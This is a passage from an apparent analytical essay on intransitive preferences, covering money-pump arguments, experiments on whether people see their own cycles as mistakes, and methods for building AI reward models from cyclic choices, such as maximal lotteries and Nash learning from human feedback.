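Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can output the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. But some absurd explanations are only slightly longer than that. The person might want nothing and simply act as she does, or her only wish might be to do whatever she is doing at each moment. Reversing the sign of both the reward function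 and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite and acts against her own preferences. For the projection, this means scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 and a tendency to pick the option she likes less.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. Their argument for this is qualitative, but the sign reversal alone shows that simplicity can't identify the reward. They conclude that the analyst must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, because these can't be inferred from observation.

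Most people would accept the assumption that nobody always picks what she likes least, but it doesn't help much with the table, since each of the first four rows describes a believable person. Tsetsos and colleagues could call their participants' cycles mistakes because they had set the right answer themselves.

### The assumption of a consistent inner chooser

Many economists assume that consistent preferences lie behind inconsistent choices, and that a person would act on them if she reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". They argue that economists who attempt it model a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The projection is a simple form of purification if the analyst treats the fitted scores as what the person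 really wants and the cyclic component as distortion.

Infante and colleagues also object that an inconsistency doesn't show which choice is wrong. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The prices then provide a standard that doesn't depend on the customer's judgment.

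They also question whether better reasoning would always produce a preference. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with full information and unlimited attention, cognitive ability and self-control. He knows exactly how each option would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this knowledge may not determine how much health is worth to him relative to enjoyment. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently.

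The same could be true of a cycle. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, argues that sound reasoning from consistent premises can't produce intransitive preferences, but he accepts that it may leave some options unranked. The flat-hunter who counts attributes may agree that counting is crude but have no exchange rate between price, location and size to use instead. Correcting her mistake would then leave the flats unranked.

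In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) defends part of the economists' project. She agrees that people who choose inconsistently don't generally have hidden consistent preferences. She also warns against relying on what a person would prefer under ideal conditions. Someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but we can't infer from that whether reading is in her interest now.

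Thoma argues that a framework by Bernheim and Rangel needs neither assumption. The framework discards only choices that are clearly mistaken, such as those of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat. If the remaining choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked. In another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification can avoid assuming an inner agent by resting on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together.

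These replies support the idea that a cycle can be a mistake by the person's own standards, but they don't justify assuming in advance that the person had one particular set of scores all along.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences tries to show that they defeat the person's own purposes. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she owns A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and finally A in exchange for B plus a small fee. She accepts all three offers and ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fee. The argument has four premises:

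1. She will pay at least a small amount for any swap she prefers.
2. She takes each offer as it comes and doesn't foresee the later ones.
3. She values the options still open to her in the same way, whatever happened earlier.
4. She ends up worse off by her own standards.

The last premise is the hardest to deny, because she prefers A to A minus the fee and could have kept A without paying. Gustafsson (2022) defends the first premise in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holding that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin. There must then be a fee small enough not to reverse the preference.

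People sometimes refuse a swap they would usually accept, which complicates the first premise. Someone with strengths of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 would accept all three offers about 32% of the time if the fee were too small to affect her. Someone with the projected scores has a consistent ranking, but she would still accept all three about 12% of the time because her choices vary randomly. Losing money this way therefore doesn't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic. The argument is about settled preferences, so it applies only once the analyst has shown that the cycle is more than random error.

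### Agents who see the trades coming

The simple pump fails if the person knows all the offers in advance. She can see that if she holds B, she will pay to swap it for A, so accepting B would leave her with A minus the fee. She would rather keep C, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing. Working backwards from the last choice in this way is called backward induction.

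Many philosophers thought that foresight had disposed of the money pump. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, had argued this himself before he discovered a pump that foresight can't stop. It relies on a trader who persists after a refusal. Gustafsson describes a version with at most three offers, in which the trader repeats any offer that she refuses:

- If she accepts C at first, the trader offers her B. If she takes B, she will then pay to get A back. If she refuses B, the trader will offer it again and she will take it. She prefers A minus the fee to B, so she accepts B the first time and ends up paying.
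- If she refuses C at first, the trader offers it again. If she then accepts, she will go on to swap C for B. If she refuses again, she will take C at the third offer. She prefers B to C, so she ends up with B.

The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus the fee and B. She prefers A minus the fee, so she accepts C and ends up paying for the option she started with.

This calculation has a weak point. To decide what would happen if she refused the first offer, she has to assume that she would go on choosing rationally after a choice that the calculation itself treats as irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, deal with this by using decision problems in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. The version in Gustafsson's book works like this:

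| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee and keep A | A minus the fee, and the offers end | The trader makes the next offer |
| Swap A for B | B, and the offers end | The trader makes the next offer |
| Swap A for C | C | A, with no fee |

She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. She would therefore accept the second offer too, because refusing it would leave her with C, and she prefers B. Refusing the first would leave her with B, and she prefers A minus the fee. So she pays at once, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that with a longer sequence she would pay more than $1,000,000, provided that adding a penny to every option doesn't change her preferences.

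One objection is that paying the fee is sensible, since she can't force her later self to refuse C. Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because the cycle is the only reason she can't count on keeping A.

### Sticking to a plan

She could also escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that decision. The philosopher Ned McClennen calls this resolute choice. When the last offer came, she would turn down C even though she prefers it to A.

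Gustafsson rejects this defence. He holds that rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so an earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse C. Rabinowicz agrees that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, but he doubts that being exploitable proves anyone irrational. To support this doubt, he compares the pump with a series of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose present probabilities don't match those she expects to hold later. Those bets also depend on a persistent bookmaker.

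A resolute person still needs a plan worth keeping. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if she would consider at least one option worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious otherwise. The flat-hunter's cycle is benign if she finds all three flats acceptable, because she can then resolve to keep the one she has. If she thinks every flat is ruled out by a better one, she has no such plan.

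An engineer could write the plan into an AI system's software, for example by forbidding the system to pay for anything it could keep for free. This would block the pumps described here, but the system would sometimes refuse a swap that it prefers, and its choices would depend on how it had reached its current position.

The person might instead say that A is worth less to her if she has paid for something she already owned. Gustafsson, like Broome, allows such redescriptions only if it is rational to care about the difference. Maurice's concern about cowardice might qualify, in which case a trader who leads him back to staying at home hasn't returned him to where he started. The money pump therefore threatens only the cycles that remain after the analyst has recorded such concerns.

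### Which preference should give way

If the argument succeeds, the person should give up at least one of her three preferences, but the argument doesn't determine which. Reversing any one of them stops the pump. Reversing C over A gives the ranking ABC, reversing A over B gives BCA, and reversing B over C gives CAB.

In the example, the projection reverses the preference for C over A, the weakest of the three. That is a reasonable guess if people make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent. But a preference can also be weak because the choice is difficult and she has thought hard about it, and a strong one may come from a habit she would disown.

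The projection also changes preferences that a money pump could not exploit. A trader can exploit preferences only if they contain a cycle, but the projection also makes their strengths add up. As a result, it can put B above A even when every preference follows the ranking ABC. Someone who objects to cycles because of money pumps has no reason to accept that change.

### Cycles that a person might defend

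Some philosophers have described cycles that seem reasonable even after reflection. Gustafsson gives an example before arguing against such preferences. Suppose you can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so in those comparisons you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, has the same structure with a thousand steps. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each time he prefers to take the money. At the top setting he would have $10 million, and he would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain.

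One reply is that small differences in pain exist even if he can't detect them in a single comparison. Suppose his average pain rating, over many trials, rises from 0 at the lowest setting to 9 at the highest. It must rise by at least 0.009 on at least one step. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy made an argument of this kind in 1997. He can compare each increase with $10,000 and find the point at which he should stop. This suggests that an analyst should collect repeated ratings of each option as well as pairwise choices.

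The man could answer that he only cares about differences he can feel. Quinn's own solution allows for this. The man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though, when he reaches it, he will prefer to go one step further. This is resolute choice again, and it leaves his cyclic preferences in place.

In the 1990s, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed a related argument about which outcomes are better, known as the spectrum argument. A slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long seems worse than a year of agony, and a slightly milder one that lasts twice as long again seems worse still. If each step reduces the intensity by 10%, then after 44 steps the pain is less than 1% as intense and lasts nearly 18 trillion years. Yet many people think that no amount of such a trivial ache could be as bad as a year of agony.

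Temkin suggests that the cycle arises because different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most between two similar pains, and intensity matters most between agony and a mild ache. Tversky's subjects similarly chose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between the extremes by the chance of winning. Alex Voorhoeve uses this resemblance to argue against the conclusion, because people's habit of ignoring small differences could produce the same judgments whether or not those judgments are right.

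Some defenders of transitivity accept that the ache really is worse and say that nobody can imagine 18 trillion years. Others deny that every step makes things worse. For example, suppose that

badness = intensity × duration / (duration + 10)

with duration in years. Extra time then matters less and less. The first six steps make the outcome worse, up to a pain that lasts 64 years, and every later step makes it better. The year of agony is also far worse than the final ache. One score per outcome can therefore agree with the spectrum argument about both ends of the chain and about every step that fits within a human lifetime. Temkin and Rachels would insist on the later steps too, but these concern durations of which nobody has any experience.

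### What people do when they see their own inconsistency

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own violations of transitivity and five other rules as mistakes. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, whose pay depended on their decisions.

Participants first decided which rules they wanted to follow, before they knew which gambles A, B and C stood for. If someone selected transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her. If she hadn't selected it, she would make that choice herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. The opposite of transitivity was to choose C over A. Of the participants, 83% selected transitivity and 11% selected its opposite.

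Participants then made 33 choices among gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Of those who had selected transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. Across all six rules, people who had selected a rule broke it about as often (30% of the time) as people who had not (24%).

Finally, each participant saw every case where her choices conflicted with a rule she had selected, with an explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

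| Response | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Opposite rule (22 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

People who violated transitivity usually changed their choices, and very few decided they no longer wanted the rule. The 66% comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

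Chance may explain part of the contrast between the columns. Six of the seven ways to change one or more of the three choices in a cycle produce a consistent ranking, but only two of the seven ways to change a consistent ranking produce a cycle. Even someone who changed her answers at random would therefore be much more likely to satisfy transitivity than its opposite. The difference in how many people dropped the rule, 5% against 50%, is better evidence that they valued transitivity.

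Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule and accounted for each person giving several answers. People changed their choices to fit the standard rule significantly more often than the opposite rule in only two of the six cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks an option from three should also pick it from any two that include it. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the independence result, with smaller effects. It didn't retest transitivity, because too few people select and then violate its opposite.

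The evidence therefore suggests that most people would call a cycle among simple money gambles a mistake, but this evidence comes from one fairly small experiment. The finding may not extend to choices about moral values, personal relationships or taste, where people may have stronger reasons to treat each comparison differently.

### Asking the agent to reconcile her choices

An analyst can use a similar procedure to decide how to treat a particular cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck mainly wanted to know whether people restored consistency, but the analyst also needs to know which choice the person changes.

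1. Show her the three choices together and ask whether she would like to change any of them, without mentioning a rule.
2. Explain that they form a cycle. Let her change any choice, keep all three, or say that she has no overall order among the options.
3. Ask for her reasons, and use them to predict her choices between options she hasn't seen.
4. Repeat the original comparisons some weeks later, without reminding her of the explanation.

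If she reverses her choice of C over A and sticks with the change, the scores should rank the options ABC. If she reverses her choice of A over B instead, they should rank them BCA, even if the projection gives a different order. If she keeps all three choices and her reason for them correctly predicts new choices, the analyst has good grounds for treating the cycle as part of what she wants.

If someone keeps her cyclic choices without giving a reason, that is only weak evidence that the cycle isn't a mistake. In 17% of the conflicts over transitivity, people kept both their choices and the rule those choices broke, which can't be a considered defence of the cycle. Some of them may have been tired. Across all the standard rules, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last. That difference could be due to chance, but the share rose from 33%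 to 65% in a version where making one's own choice cost $1.

The greatest risk is that the procedure creates the consistency it is meant to detect. People may change their answers to avoid looking foolish, or because an expert has just explained a rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such designs as involving some "education" or "preaching". In 20% of conflicts, people changed their choices to fit even the opposite rules, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unappealing.

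In an online experiment on a harder rule about mixtures of gambles, people changed their choices to fit the rule 31% of the time and to fit its opposite just as often. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the standard rule about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who scored above average did both about equally often. Agreeing with a rule is therefore not always a sign of reflection.

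To measure this pressure, the analyst can ask some people to reconsider choices that were already consistent, using the same neutral wording as in the first step. If people change consistent choices about as often as cyclic ones, the changes to cyclic choices are weak evidence that the cycle was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out this control to avoid tiring their participants further. It would be just as useful with a language model, which might change its answers just because it was asked to reconsider them.

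A person who had no order among the options may also invent one when asked to be consistent. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about SuperReasoner, who could satisfy a demand for complete preferences by filling the gaps arbitrarily. Repeating the comparisons helps to detect this. If the person broke a cycle of three options by reversing a choice at random, and has since forgotten which one, they have only about a one-in-three chance of reversing the same choice again.

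Her verdict can also depend on how the analyst asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and conclude that these assessments alone can't settle what someone wants. Relying on her verdict is a normative assumption. It is easier to defend than assuming her errors are the same size on every pair, because she can explain her answer and the analyst can test the explanation. But the analyst should vary the order and wording of the questions, and give little weight to a verdict that changes with them.

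## Choosing an objective once the cause is known

An analyst who knows what causes a cycle, and whether the person stands by it, can turn the choices into an objective in four main ways: fit one score per option, leave the contested pairs unranked, fit separate scores for each context or group, or keep the pairwise preferences and choose by comparing options directly. These methods give different answers in the example where the strengths are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A.

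### One score per option

Assigning one score to each option is reasonable if the cycle shrinks when the person answers again, or if it comes from a shortcut unrelated to what she values. In the example, the projection picks A, although the person prefers C to A about 60% of the time.

In 2015, Apesteguia and Ballester proposed the swaps index as an alternative to least squares. For each choice, it counts how many of the available options a ranking places above the one the person picked. The best ranking is the one with the lowest total. When every choice is between two options, the total is the number of choices that contradict the ranking, so the method selects the Kemeny ranking.

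With 100 choices per pair, the person in the example picks A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and C over A 60 times. The ranking ABC contradicts 27 + 27 + 60 = 114 choices. The next best rankings, BCA and CAB, contradict 140 each. The swaps index therefore ranks A first, as the projection does.

The two methods disagree when the strengths are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The projection puts B first because of its large margin over C. The swaps index puts A first because the ranking ABC contradicts 102 of the 300 choices, while BAC contradicts 112. If the majority choices contain no cycle, the ranking they form always contradicts the fewest choices. The swaps index is therefore safer when the system only needs to know which option is better.

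The swaps index only ranks the options. This isn't enough for a system that has to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, because that choice depends on how far apart the options are. Least squares gives the system numbers, but these measure how reliably the person chooses one option over another, which may differ from how strongly she prefers it.

Neither method is appropriate if the person has identified one of her choices as a mistake. The analyst should then drop that comparison and fit scores that match the other two exactly.

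| Comparison she disowns | Scores for A, B, C | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 2.0, 1.0, 0 | A |
| A over B | 0, 1.4, 0.4 | B |
| B over C | 1.0, 0, 1.4 | C |

### Leaving contested pairs unranked

If the person says she has no overall order among the options, assigning them any scores would impose one. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, published in 2009, ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. The analyst first removes clearly mistaken choices, then applies the criterion to menus of every size.

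The larger menus matter because they can break a cycle. Someone who always picks A over B, B over C and C over A has never contradicted herself on any pair, so with pairwise data alone the criterion reproduces the cycle. But she has to pick something when all three are on offer. If she picks A, she has chosen it when C was available, so the criterion no longer ranks C above A.

Nishimura's transitive core (2018) needs only the pairwise preferences. It ranks A above B if A does at least as well as B in every comparison: if B is at least as good as some option, so is A, and if some option is at least as good as A, it is also at least as good as B. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, A fails this test against B because B beats C and A doesn't.

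The table adds a fourth option, D, which she never picks when anything else is available. It assumes that she picks A whenever A, B and C are all on offer.

| Pair | Her pairwise choice | Bernheim and Rangel | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A is better | Unranked |
| B and C | B | B is better | Unranked |
| C and A | C | Unranked | Unranked |
| D and any other | The other | D is worse | D is worse |

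Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, A is the only option that nothing else beats. If she had picked B from the three, that option would have been B. The transitive core implies only that she should avoid D, and doesn't rank the rest.

The transitive core can rank two options that belong to cycles. Suppose D still loses to A and B but now beats C. The core then ranks B above D, because B also beats C, and the only option that beats B is A, which also beats D.

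Both methods assume settled preferences. The person in the 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 example picks B over A 27% of the time, so a literal reading of "never" would leave every pair unranked, and the analyst has to estimate her usual preference first. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also becomes less informative as data accumulate, because one contrary choice in any situation removes a ranking.

A system needs a rule for what to do when it faces unranked options. It could ask the person or leave things as they are. It should not treat unranked options as equally good, because it might then swap A for C and later swap C for A minus a fee. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up would prevent this.

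### Separate scores for contexts and groups

If a missing circumstance explains the cycle, and separate scores for each context predict new choices better, the analyst should use those scores. The adviser's assistant should book the nearest meeting place each day, not the place with the best average over the week. However, the system then has to know the context when it acts, and each set of scores is estimated from less data.

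This treatment can't fully explain the 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 example if its choice rates are exact, because they break the triangle inequality.

For pooled annotators, the equivalent is a separate reward model for each group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods. Developers usually cluster annotators by demographics or by their answers and fit a reward model to each cluster. Another method skips the clustering and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed rates.

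In theory, finding the groups takes only a few comparisons per annotator. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types if preferences have a fairly simple structure.

Even with separate scores, someone still has to decide how much each group counts when everyone must receive the same answer. A chatbot can often avoid that decision by offering several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a system can offer k answers such that a user prefers one of them to any competitor's single answer with probability at least k/(k + 1), or 75% with three answers. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, offering all three gives everyone their favourite. A single person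 with cyclic preferences would also have to choose from all three, and that choice is the information Bernheim and Rangel's criterion needs.

### The maximal lottery

When a system must act without asking, and no context or group explains the cycle, it can keep the pairwise preferences and draw an option at random from a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats on average. To calculate it, the analyst first finds each pair's margin, which is the share of choices for one option minus the share for the other. In the example, the margins are 46 points for A over B, 46 for B over C and 20 for C over A.

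In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

- A: 46 / (46 + 46 + 20) = 41%
- B: 20 / (46 + 46 + 20) = 18%
- C: 46 / (46 + 46 + 20) = 41%

Against A, the mix gains 20 points when it draws C and loses 46 when it draws B. The average is 0.41 × 20 − 0.18 × 46, which is zero apart from rounding. The same is true against B and C, so the mix ties with every option.

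With more options, linear programming can find the mix. If one option beats all the others, the mix consists of that option alone, so the method picks A in the example with strengths of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0, where the projection picks B. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, without ties, the method mixes options only when no option beats all the others, and that the mix then includes at least three.

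Adding exact copies of an option doesn't affect the others, as with Nash averaging, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also finds that the lottery is sensitive to who votes. In its comparisons of language models, one model beats all the others among English-language votes, so the lottery for those votes always picks it. The paper proposes a version of the lottery that guards against the worst plausible mix of voters.

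### Whose values a random mix represents

For a single person, the mix makes sense if she cares about having the option she would prefer in a direct comparison, and judges mixes by their average margin. Fishburn's theory describes such a person, who would choose the maximal lottery herself. But this assumes that a 73% choice rate means a stronger preference than a 60% one. If the difference comes from how often she makes mistakes, the analyst should use only the direction of each preference, and the mix becomes one third of each option.

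The mix is a poor choice for other people who could have produced the same rates. If the person really ranks A over B and B over C, and her choices of C over A are mistakes, the mix gives her the worst option 41% of the time. For the adviser, whose three choice rates were all two-thirds, the mix would pick the nearest place only a third of the time, while a system given the day could always find it.

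The percentages can look like the shares of a population that want each option, and an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) seems to support this reading. One type of person prefers answer Y to X, another prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y. Each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the three types are almost equally common, a Bradley–Terry reward picks a single answer, while the mix gives each answer a probability of about one third. Munos and colleagues consider the mix better aligned with the diversity of preferences.

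The match breaks down when the types are less equal in size. If the group that prefers Y to X makes up 23% of people and the other two groups 38% each, the formula gives X and Y 38% each and Z 23%. Y gets one of the two largest shares although the smallest group favours it, and Z gets the smallest share although it is the favourite of the 38% who prefer Z to Y.

The failure is more obvious with two options. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer, the maximal lottery always picks that answer. A rule that picks a random person and follows her first choice would be proportional, but it can't be computed from pairwise data alone. For example, a population split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA divides 50–50 on every pair, and so does one split evenly between BAC and CAB. Yet A is the first choice of half the first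 population and of nobody in the second.

The mix can describe a population in one sense. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. At each step, a random voter draws two balls, picks the option she prefers and relabels the other ball to match. With many balls and an occasional random relabelling, the proportions of the labels stay close to a maximal lottery most of the time. The mix is therefore where opinions might settle if people kept meeting and converting each other, which is different from what they want now.

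The better argument for using the mix with a population is that it is fair or cautious. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions. Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee about average benefit, assuming that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with her own scores between 0 and 1. If η measures how sharply her choices respond to differences in score, then for large η the maximal lottery's average benefit can fall short of the best possible by a factor of about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee better. For the Bradley–Terry winner, the factor can be at least η. These are worst cases, so they don't show which method does better in a typical population.

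### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to list their margins. Munos and colleagues therefore train it towards the mix without calculating the mix directly. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, works as follows:

1. Train a preference model that reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. It gives no separate score to either answer, so it can represent cycles.
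2. Have the language model write one answer, and have an opponent write another. The opponent is a blend of the current language model and the version from before this training.
3. Use the estimated probability that the first answer wins as the reward, and adjust the language model to make winning answers more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point.
4. Repeat with the updated language model and a new opponent.

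The opponent has to change. In the example, the best reply to an opponent that always gives answer A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. A model that jumped to the best reply each time would cycle through the three answers forever. Blending in the starting model damps this cycling, and Munos and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the training converges to a single equilibrium. Without the penalty, that equilibrium would be the maximal lottery.

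Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat a standard reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, but other settings did worse than the standard model. They say the experiment is meant to illustrate the method, not to show that it is superior. The experiment also doesn't test whether preferences between summaries contain cycles.

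The penalty strongly affects how much the cycle matters. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* uses a game with a penalty of this kind, and the following table shows that game applied to the 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 example. The payoffs are log-odds, and the starting model gives A, B and C equally often.

| Penalty weight | Trained on projected scores (A, B, C) | Nash learning (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
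| 1 | 40%, 33%, 27% | 41%, 30%, 29% |
| 0.1 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 45%, 17%, 38% |
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 42%, 17%, 42% |

The treatments nearly agree under a heavy penalty, even though 89% of the squared strength is cyclic, but under a light penalty they differ greatly on how often to give answer C. The same paper proves that Nash learning stays close to the reward-based solution whenever the part of the preferences that scores can't reproduce is small. It also criticises Nash learning as pessimistic, because the method prepares for the worst possible opponent when no real opponent exists.

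### General preference models

A preference model that reads two answers together is expensive, because ranking 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that reads each answer once. It gives each answer an even number of coordinates, and combines them in pairs:

log-odds of A over B = (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) + (a₃b₄ − a₄b₃) + …

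This is the cyclic term from the extended Elo model. The full version also weights each pair of coordinates according to the prompt. If every answer has the coordinates (score, 1), the formula reduces to the score of A minus the score of B, so Bradley–Terry is a special case.

Two coordinates per option are enough to fit the example. With A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, −0.4), the formula gives exactly 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. Any three strengths can be fitted exactly in this way, so the fit is not evidence that the cycle is real.

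A cycle in the preference model affects the trained system only if the opponent changes as the system learns. If the opponent is fixed, each answer's average log-odds against it is a single number, and training on that number is ordinary reward training. Against an opponent that gives A, B and C equally often, their averages are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, which are the projected scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their general preference model could learn cycles. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated four answers to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make a cycle, they chose three answers and judged each pair by a different criterion. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four test sets, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63%.

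This shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that anyone has them. No judge expressed these preferences. The cycles appear because the researchers changed the criterion from pair to pair without telling the model which one applied. Recording the criterion would remove them. Bradley–Terry is also a weak baseline here, since no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right.

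The evidence from training language models is mixed. In all 12 AlpacaEval comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report, models trained with general preference models had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry. But they also gave longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

### A score plus a cyclic term

Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding an ordinary score to the general preference model:

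log-odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic term for A and B

Their synthetic tests use the same kind of cycle as Zhang and colleagues', plus a fourth answer that beats the other three. The general preference model can't represent these preferences with only two coordinates, because three answers that form a cycle can't all lie within half a turn of the fourth in the same direction. The combined model can represent them by giving the fourth answer a high score. In training, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned the three comparisons with the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster than a general preference model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy.

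With Gemma-2B-it, the gain on RewardBench 2 was 1.23 points over the best general preference model and 1.70 points over plain Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain over plain Bradley–Terry was 0.85 points.

The benchmark can't show that these gains come from real cycles, because a model that gives each answer a single score could get full marks in all six sections. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes five of the sections as choices between one right answer and three wrong ones. The sixth, on ties, uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" to test whether a reward model puts every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer.

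The gains on ties are also tiny. The section has 102 prompts, so the improvement over Bradley–Terry amounts to two prompts with Gemma (37.25% to 39.22%) and one with Llama (73.53% to 74.51%).

Extra model capacity or easier training could explain the results. Removing a limit on the length of the coordinate lists raised one Llama version from 70.67 to 71.25, above the best score of the intended design, so details unrelated to cycles have effects of a similar size. Baselines also matter. On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues reported that the general preference model beat Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points with Gemma-2B-it, but the gap was 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained both.

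The "cyclic" term may not be purely cyclic. It is purely cyclic only if the coordinates average zero across answers, and Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one model. Before any weighting, this nonzero average adds a hidden score of between −0.53 and 0.53 to each answer, while the whole term can't exceed 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may capture some of the ordinary ranking.

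Their training schedule supports the same conclusion. Over three rounds, it raised the weight on the cyclic term from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42 and lowered the weight on the score from 2 to 1.71 to 1.58. With the Llama preference model, this produced a length-corrected win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.6% for both constant equal weights and plain Bradley–Terry, and 38.7% with the weights reversed. But with the Gemma preference model, constant weights beat Bradley–Terry by 43.0% to 40.1%, so the cyclic term was sometimes useful.

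A better test would compare the combined model with one that has as many extra parameters but can't represent cycles, such as Bertrand and colleagues' strength and consistency model. Both would have to predict new judgments by the same people on all three pairs of a triangle. Researchers did hold out data from the Chatbot Arena votes, and models that allow cycles gained almost nothing there.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

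The third column applies each treatment to the 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 example.

| What the tests found | Treatment | Choice among A, B and C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle is within noise or fades on repetition | Fit one score, and check it against the swaps index | A | May reverse a real preference |
| A bias such as answer position causes it | Correct the bias, then fit one score | Depends on the bias | Needs a model of the bias |
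| The person disowns one comparison | Drop it and fit the rest | A, B or C | Relies on her verdict |
| She has no order among the options | Leave them unranked | None | Needs a default or a question |
| A context or group explains it | Fit separate scores | The best for each context or group | Needs more data and the right label |
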